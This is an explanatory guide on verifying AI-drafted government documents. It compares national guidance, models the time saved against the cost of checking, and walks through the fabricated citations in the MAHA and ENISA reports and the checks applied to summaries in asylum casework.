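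The Australian Government's *Using public generative AI tools safely and responsibly* covers tools such as ChatGPT that anyone can use. AI must not make final decisions on government advice, services or outputs, and staff remain responsible for what they create, share or use. They are to check outputs for "fairness, accuracy and bias", but the guidance gives no method for doing so. Its firmest rule is that staff may enter information classified as OFFICIAL into these tools, subject to their agency's policy, but nothing more sensitive.

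New Zealand puts more of the responsibility on the agency. Under the government's *Responsible AI Guidance for the Public Service* (2025), agencies are to test a system's outputs across a range of scenarios before deploying it and keep monitoring it afterwards. They should involve people at every stage, from design to the moderation of outputs. Testing outputs this way can reveal patterns that no single reviewer would see, such as a tool regularly dropping negatives from interview notes, but it cannot show whether a particular summary is right.

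The UK Cabinet Office's *Guidance to civil servants on use of generative AI*, last updated in January 2024 and since superseded, required civil servants to cross-check all facts and to cite the tool in a footnote with its web address. Both requirements were stricter than much of what other governments now ask. The guidance also barred civil servants from using public tools for papers on policy changes, but only because the prompt would reveal the government's plans. The dispute over the Home Office's asylum tools shows how differently people can read the human control principle in the later AI Playbook.

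The sources disagree most clearly about whether review can make any document acceptable. If a model writes an entire policy statement and a senior official approves it unchanged, that breaks Oregon's rule, however carefully the official read it. It may not break Australia's, because a person made the final decision. Oregon's position is safer for a document that many people will rely on, since an official who has had to write part of it must at least have thought about the subject. The sources also differ on disclosure. The UK's old guidance required it, Woods recommends it for external documents but leaves the choice to the agency, and British Columbia's checklist does not mention it.

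### Which rules an auditor can check

A rule is auditable if someone who was not there can tell from the file whether staff followed it, and much of the guidance is not auditable.

| Rule | Issued by | What an auditor could look for |
|---|---|---|
| A supervisor approves certain documents | Woods | The recorded approval |
| The reviewer's seniority matches the importance of the content | Woods | The reviewer's name and grade, if the agency has defined what matches what |
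| AI output is never the only source | Woods; Cabinet Office | Another source in the file |
| A footnote cites the tool | Cabinet Office | The footnote, though a missing one does not prove that nobody used AI |
| Staff verify names, dates, figures and citations | Government of British Columbia | Nothing, unless the reviewer noted what they compared with what |
| AI does not make the final decision | Woods; Australian Government | A signature, which looks the same either way |
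| Staff never assume that output is accurate | Woods | Nothing |
| Staff check for fairness, accuracy and bias | Australian Government | Nothing |

British Columbia's list is the easiest to improve. If reviewers write the source's page number beside each name, date and figure as they verify it, an auditor can pick five and repeat the check. This adds a few seconds per item for a reviewer who already has the source open. It is meant to add much more time for a reviewer who doesn't, because they have to open the source to find the page number.

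Even an auditable rule has little effect if staff do not know it or nobody enforces it. In the Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), some users had not read the security guidance or thought it irrelevant to their role. No interviewee mentioned the requirement to add a departmental disclaimer to work done with AI, although some people added it during observed tasks. In the US Congress, offices mostly set their own AI rules. In a Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), nobody the reporters asked knew of a staff member whom the House or Senate had formally disciplined for breaking its rules.

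### Whether checking leaves any time saved

A simple formula helps to decide whether a kind of document is worth drafting with AI at all:

N = d − v − p(1 − c)L

N is the net gain in minutes per document. The tool saves d minutes of drafting, and checking takes v minutes. The chance that the draft contains a material error is p, the reviewer's catch rate is c, and an uncaught error takes L minutes to deal with. The last term is the average time spent on uncaught errors across all documents.

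The following figures are invented for illustration. A tool saves 120 minutes on a report, checking takes 45 minutes, and one draft in ten contains a material error. If the reviewer misses the error, the office spends 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours, answering the complaint, correcting the record and deciding again. If the reviewer catches 70% of such errors, the office spends an average of 0.1 × 0.3 × 2,000 = 60 minutes per report dealing with the rest, so the net saving is N = 120 − 45 − 60 = 15 minutes. If the reviewer catches 40%, that average rises to 120 minutes and N falls to −45 minutes. The office breaks even at a catch rate of 62.5%.

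Skipping the check gives N = 120 − 0.1 × 2,000 = −80. Even the poor reviewer is better than none, but writing the report without AI would be better than either.

More checking can also take more time than it saves. Suppose a second person spends another 45 minutes and raises the catch rate from 70% to 90%. That avoids 0.1 × 0.2 × 2,000 = 40 minutes of expected lost time, slightly less than the 45 minutes spent. If an uncaught error led to 5,000 minutes of lost time, the same check would avoid 100. A second reviewer is therefore worth having for the briefing and the evidence review but not for the email.

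The formula leaves out two things that can reverse the result. The first is errors in documents written without AI. If one human-written report in fifty went out with a material error, the office would lose an average of 40 minutes per report, and switching to AI would avoid this loss. N would then be +55 with the better reviewer and −5 with the poorer one.

The formula also omits harm to people outside the office. L counts officials' time, so a claimant who loses a month's income and never complains adds nothing to it. An office that relied on the formula alone would give the least weight to mistakes about people who are unlikely to appeal. Legal duties and the ban on generated reasons come first, and the formula applies only to the checking decisions they leave open.

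An office can measure d and v by timing the work. To estimate p, it can have someone check a few dozen drafts exhaustively and count the material errors. The catch rate is the hardest to estimate because nobody knows about the errors that everyone missed. Researchers therefore plant errors in drafts and count how many of them reviewers find.

### What the trials measured

No published trial has measured all five quantities. The best-known British figure comes from the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), in which 20,000 government employees used the assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams from October to December 2024. The 7,115 survey respondents reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. Each chose a range, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour", and the researchers calculated the average from the middle of each range, counting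 the top one as 60 minutes.

Nobody timed the work, and there was no comparison group without the tool. If respondents accounted for their own checking time, the 26 minutes is an estimate of d − v for the person drafting. It does not include colleagues' review time or the harm from errors that got through, so it is not an estimate of N.

The Department for Work and Pensions improved on this by comparing 1,716 users with 2,535 staff who had no licence. After adjusting for differences in job, background and enthusiasm for AI, it estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. Users' own estimates were higher, with 30% thinking they saved more than an hour a day and another 33% between half an hour and an hour. Their answers average about 37 minutes by the Government Digital Service's method. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but the gap is a good reason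 to distrust users' own estimates. The 19-minute figure also relies on self-reported times, and the licences went to volunteers and nominees, so users' keenness may explain part of the difference.

The Department for Business and Trade asked people to record each task in a diary for a week. It counted the time as lost if they did not use the output or did the task only because they had the tool. With this correction, the average saving fell from 1.5 hours to 1.3 on written reports and briefings, from 2 hours to 0.6 on data analysis, and from 0.8 hours to zero on presentations. The average saving on emails was 0.2 hours, or 12 minutes.

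The 78 minutes (1.3 hours) saved on reports is close to the 75 minutes left after checking in the example above. The Government Digital Service found a saving of only 24 minutes for drafting documents. If that were the saving on one report, and errors were as likely and as expensive as in the example, reviewers would have to catch 88% of them for the office to break even. Whether AI drafting looks worthwhile can therefore depend on which of two government surveys of the same product the office uses.

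Users reported spending less time on quality assurance than without the tool in 51% of diary entries for emails and 48% for meeting summaries. For slides and computer code, they reported spending more time in about 30% of entries. Checks could have been shorter because the drafts had fewer errors or because people looked less carefully. In interviews, some users admitted that they did not check every output, for instance when they were not going to share it.

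The department asked 300 people whether they had met false or misleading information presented as fact. Of these, 22% said they had, 43% said they had not, 11% were unsure and 22% did not answer. The 22% who said they had are a share of users, so this figure is not the error rate p. Respondents logged 1,424 uses in the diary week, nearly five each. If they worked at that rate for about five weeks, each saw about 25 outputs. About one output in a hundred would then have to be both false and noticed for 22% of users to report one. Either Copilot rarely produced false information or its users rarely noticed it, and the survey does not show which.

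Only one of these trials, at the Central Bank of Ireland, compared randomly formed groups with and without AI. Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Generative AI Value in a Public Sector Context*, gave 143 staff one of two tasks. In the documents task, answering questions about an insurer's long annual report, people with AI took 33 minutes on average and those without it took 50. Graders who did not know who had used AI scored the AI group's answers 17% higher. In the data task, people with AI scored 12% lower, with 32.3 points out of 40 against 36.5, and were no faster.

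The speed result matters here because participants reported cross-checking the tool's answers against the document, so the 33 minutes included some verification. However, participants timed themselves. The quality gain is less certain because graders marked down answers that said little more than yes or no. On two questions that invited such answers, 35% and 25% of the group without AI gave them, but hardly anyone with AI did, because the tool wrote at length. AI users did worse on questions that required collecting information from across the report, where a reviewer would also have the most trouble finding omissions.

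Many participants in the data task were data professionals who had chosen it, so they may have had little to gain from AI. But the Department for Business and Trade saw the same pattern when it watched people work in Excel. Copilot users took 25 minutes and scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, while the others took under 21 minutes and scored 2.7. Each group had only three people, so this result proves little on its own.

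All four trials used tools from 2024 or early 2025. Models have improved a great deal since, and the results for data analysis are probably the most out of date. An office should time its own staff on current tools before relying on these figures to adopt or reject a use. Some officials remain unconvinced by general-purpose assistants. In *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?*, Bowie (2026) quotes a pseudonymous senior official who sees no good evidence that Copilot's benefits justify its price and who prefers tools built for a single job.

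Such tools can save a lot of time in total while leaving little for checking each document. Bowie reports that Justice Transcribe, which summarises meetings between probation officers and the people they supervise, saved over 25,000 hours on more than 150,000 meetings, or about ten minutes per meeting. If that figure does not already account for checking, an officer who spent ten minutes comparing each summary with the recording would use up all the time saved.

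### When one office saves the time and another does the checking

Lawyers in the House Office of Legislative Counsel write bills for members of the US House of Representatives. They increasingly receive drafts that congressional staff or outside groups have written with Claude or ChatGPT. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* (2026) cites a Politico report in which a person who has advised the office says it spends more time fixing these drafts than it would spend writing the bills itself.

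This is one anonymous person's judgement, and nobody has published timings. The head of the office, Warren Burke, was more cautious in written testimony in March 2026, saying he was "bracing for AI to expand our workload". He added that text from outside often takes significantly longer to review and revise, whether a person or a computer wrote it. Requests rose by 72% in the first 60 days of the current Congress compared with the same period of the previous one, but by only 5.7% over the first 13 months. These counts do not show whether each request now takes longer.

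The errors described to Politico make the claim plausible. A former head of the office said that AI has trouble determining whether a sum of money should be a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. Another person cited a bill that defines "state" as the 50 states, which can exclude Washington, D.C. and tribal nations from a federal programme. To correct such a clause, a reviewer must first find out what the member wanted, which is also the first step in drafting from scratch. The generated text therefore saves the lawyer no work, and somebody still has to read it.

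In the formula, the staffer gains d and the lawyer spends v. The congressional staffer has good reason to keep using the tool and would truthfully report saving time in a survey, even if the House as a whole lost time on every bill. The same can happen in a ministry where junior officials write drafts and their managers correct them. A fair estimate of v includes the minutes spent by everyone who handles the draft, so the office has to time the people who receive generated text as well as those who produce it.

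## Checking citations, quotations and figures

Anyone who verifies a briefing or an evidence review has to compare its citations, quotations and figures with their sources. For each citation, the reviewer should answer five questions in this order:

1. Does the work exist?
2. Are its author, title, journal, date and identifier right?
3. Does the cited page support the claim?
4. Is the quotation exact, if there is one?
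5. Is this the latest version of the work?

The first question usually takes a minute or two to answer, and if the answer is no, the others no longer apply. Each later question catches errors that all the earlier ones miss.

A White House report of May 2025 shows what happens when nobody checks the citations. The Make America Healthy Again (MAHA) commission, led by the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., wrote *Making Our Children Healthy Again*, a 73-page report on chronic illness in children. A week after publication, NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don’t Exist* revealed that seven of the report's more than 500 sources seemed not to exist. Kennedy's department, HHS, described the problems as "minor citation and formatting errors".

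### Does the work exist?

One of the seven references named the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes as first author of a paper on adolescents' mental health during the pandemic. It gave the journal as *JAMA Pediatrics*, volume 176, issue 12. Tuquero (2025), a reporter for the fact-checking outlet PolitiFact, searched for the title and found no such article, followed the link to an error page, and used the volume and issue number to find a different article by different authors. Keyes told NOTUS that she had not written the paper.

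Reviewers need several tests to establish whether a cited work exists, because each can mislead. A search engine may miss an old report or a translated title, and it may return documents that cite a paper that does not exist. When NOTUS searched Google for the exact title of a study on asthma drugs cited in the MAHA report, the only result was the report itself. A reviewer should therefore count a work as found only after opening it, or at least its entry on the publisher's site or in a library catalogue. A dead link may just reflect a reorganised website. For a journal article, the best test is the issue's contents page, which lists everything in the issue.

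A plausible title does not show that a paper exists. Keyes does study adolescents' mental health, and Harold Farber, the supposed first author of the asthma paper, is a lung specialist who has published on the same drugs. An invented reference that names a real researcher in the field can be believable even to an expert. Knowing the field can also make a reviewer less likely to look the paper up.

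A well-formed identifier does not show that a citation is real. Most journal articles have a digital object identifier (DOI), a code that the publisher registers so that links keep working when web pages move. It consists of a number for the publisher, a slash and a suffix, such as "peds.2007-2825" for one article in the journal *Pediatrics*. A model can easily produce another code in that style, and the reviewer cannot tell from the code alone whether anyone registered it. The reviewer has to look it up and check that the title matches the citation, because an invented code may happen to belong to another paper.

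### Are the details right?

A reference can lead to a real work and still misdescribe it. The New York Times' *White House Health Report Included Fake Citations* (2025) describes a reference in the health report to a 2005 paper in *The Lancet* on drug advertising. A paper with that title exists, but it appeared in a different journal five years earlier, under another author's name. It was also an expert's opinion piece, not a study, so readers given the correct details would have seen that the evidence was weaker than it looked. Another reference, to a paper on sleep and inflammation, gave the wrong journal, listed a co-author who had not worked on the paper and left out one who had.

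The reviewer should compare the whole entry, including every author, with the publisher's record, because Topaz and colleagues found that models often list the correct first author followed by invented co-authors. Replacing the draft's entry with the publisher's own citation is quicker and safer.

Sorting the reference list by title or link takes another minute and can reveal contradictions. The Washington Post counted 522 footnotes in the MAHA report, at least 37 of which appeared more than once. The report cited one magazine article on school recess twice, each time with a different wrong author, according to the Post's article, reprinted in the Daily Herald as *White House MAHA Report may have garbled science by using AI*.

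### Does the source support the claim?

A reference with correct details may still not support the claim it is cited for. The reviewer has to open the work at the cited page and check whom the researchers studied, where and when, what they measured, and what they compared it with. Reading the abstract is often enough to reject a citation, but accepting one usually requires more. NOTUS asked several researchers whether the MAHA report had described their work correctly, then did the same with the corrected version. The table shows some of the mismatches.

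| What the MAHA report used the work to show | What the work covered | Version of the report |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy works as well as psychiatric medicine, or better | Antidepressants compared with each other and with placebo, but no therapy | Original |
| Screen time affects children's sleep | College students | Original |
| Therapy works better than medicine for children | Adults | Corrected |
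| Doctors overprescribe steroids for mild asthma in the US | One public insurance programme in Texas, with data from 2011 to 2015 | Corrected |
| School recess has declined since the 1970s | The classroom behaviour of children aged 8 and 9, with and without daily recess | Corrected |

In the last row, the White House kept the three authors' names but changed the title, journal and year to those of a real study. Every detail in the reference was then correct, but the study does not measure whether recess has declined.

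### Why a real replacement does not rescue the claim

The White House replaced all seven citations to nonexistent works within hours. According to NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Has Been Updated to Replace Citations That Didn’t Exist*, it replaced five with completely different sources and two with real studies by the same authors. Whoever chose the replacements was looking for sources to support sentences that were already written. Such a search turns up works on the right topic, but they can easily contradict the sentences they are cited for.

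A sentence that relies on a fabricated citation has no evidence behind it. The author can delete it, or look for research on the question and rewrite the sentence to match the findings. The White House partly took the second course for asthma. It had originally claimed that 25–40% of mild cases were "overprescribed", citing the paper Farber never wrote. It replaced the figure with "evidence of overprescription" and cited his real study of the Texas programme. Farber still objected, because he had found a problem in only one programme and thinks that doctors both overprescribe and underprescribe.

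These changes to the text make the department's explanation hard to accept. Tuquero notes that the invented references were correctly formatted, and readers can still find a work when its reference has a formatting error, such as a missing issue number.

The department had a point that the substance could still be sound, because a false reference does not make a statement false. Keyes told The New York Times that her research had found rising depression and anxiety among adolescents. The sentence citing her supposed paper put anxiety symptoms at 20–25% of adolescents and depressive symptoms at 15–20%. The replacement source, from the health policy organisation KFF, gives 21% and 17%, which fits both ranges. The sentence's other claim, that girls had much higher rates, needs a separate check. Tuquero concluded that the replacements backed the report's findings, but NOTUS found some that did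 not, so a reviewer has to open each one to be sure.

### Quotations and versions

A draft can represent a source fairly and still contain invented quotations. To check a quotation, the reviewer searches the source for four or five distinctive words from the quotation, then compares the whole passage word by word. If the search finds nothing, the words may still be there, because many searches miss text that is split across lines or on scanned pages. The reviewer also reads the sentences before and after the quotation, because a report may quote an opinion in order to reject it, and a model that summarises the report may attribute that opinion to the report's author.

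The reviewer should also check where a quotation originated. In *Hennepin*, the judge called the faulty references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher, had used exactly that phrase about the MAHA report more than a year earlier, in an interview with Tuquero. An official who wants to quote the phrase should check in the opinion whether the judge was quoting someone.

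Finally, the source may have changed since somebody downloaded it. A statistics office may have revised a table, a journal may have retracted a paper, or a legislature may have amended a law. A saved copy won't show these changes, so the reviewer has to check the publisher's current page for a newer edition, a correction or a retraction. The MAHA report went through several versions in its first week, and at least 18 of its citations changed, so anyone who cites it needs to record which version they read.

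### How 26 wrong footnotes went unnoticed

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published two reports in October and November 2025 that cited web pages that did not exist. Der Spiegel counted 26 wrong footnotes out of 492 in the October report, a yearly survey of threats, according to heise's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*. Researchers at the Westfälische Hochschule, a German university of applied sciences, noticed the problem when some passages did not make sense to them and they tried the links. One of the researchers, Christian Dietrich, said that a single click would have been enough to catch it.

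An error rate of 26 in 492 footnotes, or about 5%, is low enough to escape a casual check. A reviewer who checked ten footnotes at random would have had about a 58% chance of finding no errors. With twenty, the chance would have been about 33%. The wrong footnotes were also spread over nearly 90 pages, and most people do not read footnotes.

In *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025*, Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues (2025) thank national liaison officers, the network of EU incident response teams and several industry groups for their "feedback and validation". These experts presumably judged the content, which was their area of expertise. Unless an office names someone to check the footnotes, each expert can reasonably assume that someone else has done it.

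One person could have tried every link in about two hours, at 15 seconds each. This would have caught dead links, but not working links to pages that do not support the text.

A reader could have suspected one of the dead links without clicking it. The link supposedly led to a Microsoft page about a group of Russian hackers and contained the name APT29. Microsoft calls the group Midnight Blizzard and, as the journalist who posts as hatr points out, is very particular about such names. A reader would have needed to know Microsoft's terminology to notice this, but not to click the link and find that it was dead.

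### What the errors prove about AI

ENISA admitted to Der Spiegel that it had used AI for "minor editorial revisions" and attributed the mistakes to human error. AI probably produced the false links, though ENISA's statement does not confirm it. If AI added them while polishing a finished draft, an earlier check of the references would have missed them. An office should verify the final text and recheck anything edited afterwards.

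The best evidence of AI use in the MAHA report is the word "oaicite", which the Post found in some of the web addresses. ChatGPT users have reported the same word in its output, so somebody almost certainly copied those references from ChatGPT. That does not prove that ChatGPT invented the seven missing works or wrote any of the text. One of the addresses containing the word was for a newspaper's product guide on baby formula. Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, called the errors characteristic of generative AI but said he did not know whether the government had used it. The White House referred the question to HHS, which did not answer it. AI is still by far the most likely source of the invented studies.

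Published accounts of the evidence differ. Tech Policy Press' *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* reports that the Post found the marker in "dozens" of footnotes, but the Post article, as reprinted by the Daily Herald, says "some" and describes two.

A reviewer can correct an error without knowing who or what made it. The note to the author should record what the check found, for example "no such article in this issue", and should not accuse the author of using AI.

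### Checking a figure

To check a figure, the reviewer finds the source table, recomputes the figure, and checks that its unit, period and direction match those in the draft. Checking against a news story or summary that repeats the figure is not enough, as an economist in Hawaii found in 2026.

On 29 June, the University of Hawaiʻi's economic research organisation published a report by Michael Roberts and a doctoral student, Ethan Hartley. They argued that Oʻahu needed no new power plants because large solar farms would be cheaper. The governor, who supports a proposed gas plant, called the report "baloney". The local electricity company, which wants to upgrade a plant of its own, pointed to a mistake in the price of solar power. In a statement summarised by Civil Beat (2026), Roberts explained that the report's figure of 8 to 12 cents per kilowatt-hour for large solar farms was the 2018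 price, which had since risen to between 21 and 23 cents.

Roberts's published correction introduced a worse error. He wrote that contract prices for solar power with battery storage on the US mainland had been "flat to falling" between 2018 and 2024, when they had doubled. He had taken the statement from an AI assistant's summary of a study by Berkeley Lab, a US research laboratory. "It looked right to me," he said in Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *UHERO fellow admits error in energy report came from AI* (2026), admitting that he had not checked it.

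The first error concerned the period and the second the direction. Checking the heading of the price column would have revealed that the 8 to 12 cents dated from 2018. For the direction, Roberts needed only two numbers from the study, the average price in the first year and in the last. The percentage change is:

change = (new value − old value) ÷ old value × 100

If a price rises from 10 to 22 cents, roughly the midpoints of the two Hawaiian ranges, the change is (22 − 10) ÷ 10 × 100 = 120%. A flat or falling price would give zero or a negative number. The reviewer should also check the years in between, because a price can end higher than it began and still have fallen recently.

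A draft that combines sources can confuse their units. Energy studies often give prices in dollars per megawatt-hour, and $100 per megawatt-hour is the same as 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A draft can also mistake forecasts for observations. Roberts found that he had treated projected mainland solar prices as actual prices, and the actual prices were higher.

One phrase in the MAHA report needed several of these checks. It stated that antipsychotic prescriptions for children had increased by 800% between 1993 and 2009, but the study it cited found an eight-fold increase from 1995 to 2005. The period is wrong, and so is the percentage, because an eight-fold increase takes 100 prescriptions to 800, a rise of 700%. Together, the mistakes understate the growth, at about 15% a year instead of 23%, so they did not help the report's argument.

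Dates alone can show that a claim is false. The MAHA report attributed a 40-fold increase in diagnoses between 1994 and 2003 to the fifth edition of the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses. The New York Times pointed out that this edition was not published until 2013.

After his correction failed, Roberts audited the whole report and found more errors, including an overstated cost for the gas project. He acknowledged that some of them had made the case against the project look stronger than it was. Authors tend to check figures that support their argument less carefully than figures that contradict it, so a reviewer with little time should start with the figures that help the argument most.

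Roberts withdrew the report on 7 July to correct and reissue it. He still considers solar the cheapest option. The Hawaiʻi State Energy Office concluded in its *Review of the Hartley/Roberts Report on Hawaiʻi’s Electricity Future* that nobody should base major decisions about Oʻahu's electricity system on the report.

### A paragraph checked line by line

Everything in this example is invented, including the sources. A municipal official receives a draft with the following paragraph:

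> Hospital admissions after falls at home rose by 12% between 2021 and 2024 [1]. Research shows that stairlifts prevent falls among people over 75 [2]. The average wait for a stairlift has fallen to 38 days, which the Audit Office calls "a marked improvement" [3].
>
> [1] Regional Health Board (2025), *Hospital Admissions 2024*, p. 31.
> [2] Okafor, Lindholm and Petit (2022), "Stairlifts and Falls in Later Life", *Journal of Domestic Adaptation* 14(3), pp. 201–215, with a DOI.
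> [3] Audit Office (2023), *Waiting Times for Home Adaptations*, p. 17.

The times are estimates for a reviewer who has access to the journal.

| Step | Result | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| [1] Find the work and compare the details | It exists, and the details are right | 1 |
| Recompute the 12% | 400 admissions in 2021 and 448 in 2024; 48 ÷ 400 = 12%, as in the draft | 2 |
| Check unit, period and direction | The unit and period match. But there were 460 admissions in 2022 and 455 in 2023, so the number has been falling since 2022 | 2 |
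| Look for a newer version | There is none | 1 |
| [2] Search for the title | No result | 1 |
| Look up the DOI | Not found | 1 |
| Open the contents page of the issue | The issue ends at page 188 and has no such article | 2 |
| [3] Find the work | It exists | 1 |
| Compare the details | The year is 2024 | 1 |
| Read page 17 and check the figure | The wait fell from 44 to 38 working days, or about 53 calendar days. It ends with the decision, before anyone installs a stairlift | 3 |
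| Search for the quotation | The source has "some improvement" | 1 |
| Look for a newer version | A correction notice changes 38 working days to 41 | 2 |

The reviewer has spent 18 minutes and found something wrong in every sentence. The first sentence has to go, because admissions have fallen two years in a row. So does the claim about stairlifts, unless the author can find real research on it, which could take an afternoon. The rest becomes:

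> Hospital admissions after falls at home were 12% higher in 2024 than in 2021, but have declined since 2022 [1]. The average wait for a decision on a stairlift has dropped from 44 to 41 working days [3].

A report with ten such paragraphs would take three hours to check, more than the two hours of drafting that the tool saved in the earlier example. About seven of the 18 minutes went on finding out whether the works existed and whether the references described them correctly. An author who collects the sources before drafting, and lets the model write only from those, saves the reviewer most of those seven minutes. The reviewer still needs the other eleven minutes to check figures and quotations and look for newer versions.

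## Checking summaries of interviews, meetings and case files

A summary of an interview rarely has footnotes, so the reviewer has to find the source passage behind each statement to check for inventions and distortions. The reviewer also has to read the source to find anything the summary should have included but left out.

### The two-way check on a short interview

In this invented example, Mr Hale asks his municipality for emergency housing. These are his answers in an interview on 12 March, without the questions:

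> 1. I've been on my brother's sofa since February. He says I can stay as long as I need.
> 2. I left the flat because the landlord told me he was selling it. I never got anything in writing.
> 3. I work at a bakery, about 20 hours a week, but it varies.
> 4. I asked for more hours. My manager said she'd see after Easter.
> 5. My daughter's six. She used to stay with me every other weekend, but there's no room for her now.
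> 6. I have epilepsy. I had a seizure in the shower in January.
> 7. So somebody has to be around when I wash.
> 8. About my brother, he did say that, but his wife wants me out by the end of the month.

A language model produces this summary:

> Mr Hale has been staying with his brother since February and can remain there as long as he needs. He left his flat after his landlord gave notice. He works 20 hours a week at a bakery and will work more after Easter. His six-year-old daughter stays with him every other weekend. He has looked for private flats without success.

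To trace the summary back, the reviewer takes these steps:

1. Split each sentence into single statements.
2. Find the passage behind each statement and write its number, page or recording time beside it.
3. Compare who did what, when, how much, and how sure the speaker was.
4. Search the rest of the source for the same subject, because people correct themselves.

| Statement | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
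| He has stayed with his brother since February | 1 | Supported |
| He can remain as long as he needs | 1 and 8 | Out of date by the end of the interview: his brother's wife wants him out this month |
| His landlord gave notice | 2 | Changed: the landlord mentioned a sale and put nothing in writing |
| He works 20 hours a week | 3 | Nearly right, but the hours vary |
| He will work more after Easter | 4 | Changed: his manager promised only to see |
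| His daughter stays every other weekend | 5 | Changed: she used to |
| He has looked for private flats | None | Invented |

The statement about the brother is the easiest to misjudge, because Answer 1 supports it almost word for word and a reviewer who stopped there would accept it.

To find omissions, the reviewer works in the other direction:

1. Before opening the summary, list what the decision depends on. Here that might be where Mr Hale can sleep and until when, why he left his flat, his income, his children and his health.
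2. Read the source from beginning to end and mark every passage that bears on the list.
3. Look for each marked passage in the summary, and add it if its absence could change the decision.
4. If the source has nothing on an item, write "not discussed".

This finds answers 6 and 7. Without them, the municipality might put Mr Hale in a hostel where nobody would hear him fall in the shower. Tracing could not have found them, because the summary has no sentence about his health to trace. The list also shows that nobody asked about savings. A later reader could mistake this gap in the interview for a gap in the summary.

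The corrected version keeps the numbers of the answers, so that the next official can repeat the check:

> Mr Hale has slept on his brother's sofa since February (1). His brother said he could stay as long as he needed, but his brother's wife wants him out by the end of March (1, 8). He left his flat after the landlord told him it was for sale; he received nothing in writing (2). He works about 20 hours a week at a bakery and has asked for more (3, 4). His six-year-old daughter used to stay every other weekend but now has no room (5). He has epilepsy, had a seizure in January and needs someone nearby when he washes (6, 7). We did not discuss savings or his search for a home.

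### What the check costs, and cheaper substitutes

Reading the source takes up most of the time needed to check a summary. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute and read at about 240, so the transcript of a one-hour meeting has about 9,000 words and takes about 38 minutes to read. Using the search function to trace ten statements from the summary back to the transcript might take ten minutes. Some software displays the source passage next to each sentence of the summary, but it cannot show passages that the summary leaves out.

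An official who attended a routine meeting can write down the four or five points that mattered, then open the summary and check that it includes them. This takes two minutes and catches the omission of any important point she remembers. It does not replace reading the source when an error could change a decision.

Another option is to send the summary to the person interviewed, who knows best what it should include. Some people will not read the summary, or will not dare to contradict an official, so their silence does not prove it is right. If the person interviewed changes their account, the file should keep both versions.

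The transcript may also be wrong, since software usually produces it. Speech recognition can turn "can't" into "can", and a summary that matches the transcript will then be false. The reviewer should check any name, figure or negative on which the decision depends against the recording, so the office has to keep the recording until that check is done.

Case files contain documents that contradict each other and go out of date. It helps to start from the file's index and mark which documents the summary draws on, because the model may have missed one. For each statement, the reviewer then checks whether a later document replaced the source and whether the source reported a finding or only an allegation. The reviewer should trace each statement to the original document rather than an earlier summary, since Liu and colleagues found that one model's unsupported diagnoses can carry over into another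 model's text.

### The Home Office pilots

In 2024, the UK Home Office tested its tools for summarising asylum interviews and searching country policy information before giving them to all its caseworkers. The interview transcripts can be 50 pages or longer. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compares officials who had each tool with officials who did not.

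| | Interview summaries | Policy searches |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot period | May to June and September to October 2024 | October to December 2024 |
| Officials with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Officials without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes (32%) | 37 minutes |
| Survey answers used | 26 | 39 |
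| Interviews with users | 11 | 10 |

The summary cut the time officials spent reviewing a transcript by 23 minutes, or 32%, which implies that they took about 72 minutes without it and 49 with it. The search tool saved about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 while the official was writing the decision.

Technical specialists read every summary before any official saw it. They removed 9% for being inaccurate or incomplete, and officials handled those cases without the tool. Of the users who received the remaining summaries, 23% (probably six people, as only 26 survey answers counted) were not fully confident in them. In the same survey, 77% said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information.

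The summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers left out these references to keep the pilot technically simple, and some users said they saved little time as a result. The search tool supplied references, but officials still had to open the full policy document. Users found its information and references sufficient for 82% of their queries, though only 54% of survey respondents wanted to keep using it.

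Assessors also reviewed a sample of decisions from each group and upheld a similar share in both. In the interview summary pilot, none of their reasons for rejecting a decision concerned the tool. The Home Office concluded that the tools had neither improved nor harmed decision quality.

### What the pilots cannot show

That conclusion applies only to summaries that a specialist had already approved. The specialists had removed the worst summaries, so the pilot was a weak test of whether officials notice a bad one. The 9% is a minimum, because it counts only the errors the specialists caught.

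The only test of over-reliance was to ask users about it. None of the 11 people interviewed felt that a summary had influenced their decision or could do so, since it did not replace any stage of the process. They may have been right, but an official who missed a fact because the summary omitted it would give the same answer, because she would not know she had missed it.

The comparison of decision quality was too small to detect a modest effect. Even if assessors had scored all 334 cases with summaries and all 95 without, and rated about half of each group satisfactory, a gap of up to about 11 percentage points could have arisen by chance. They scored only a sample, and the Home Office does not give its size.

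The scores are also doubtful. They come from Calibre, the Home Office's system for recording quality assessments. In *An inspection of asylum casework*, the independent borders inspector, Tuckett (2026), could not reconcile his team's figures from Calibre with the department's. For the 12 months to October 2025, his inspectors calculated that 54% of decisions were satisfactory, while the Home Office's figure was 62%. That eight-point difference is larger than many effects a summary tool might have.

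The Home Office also acknowledges that it chose the offices because they were available, that participants logged their own times, and that there were too few cases to test for differences between most groups of applicants. It says it has completed equality assessments for both tools.

The 23-minute saving counts only the official's time. If a specialist needed more than 23 minutes to compare a summary with a 50-page transcript, the two people together lost time.

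### Do officials still read the whole transcript?

The summary tool became operational on 27 April 2026. The next day, the minister told Parliament in a written answer that decision-makers must read all evidence and case notes before deciding a claim (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*). If they do, this answers much of the legal challenge to the tools, but it is unclear how a summary can save 23 minutes if the official must still read the transcript.

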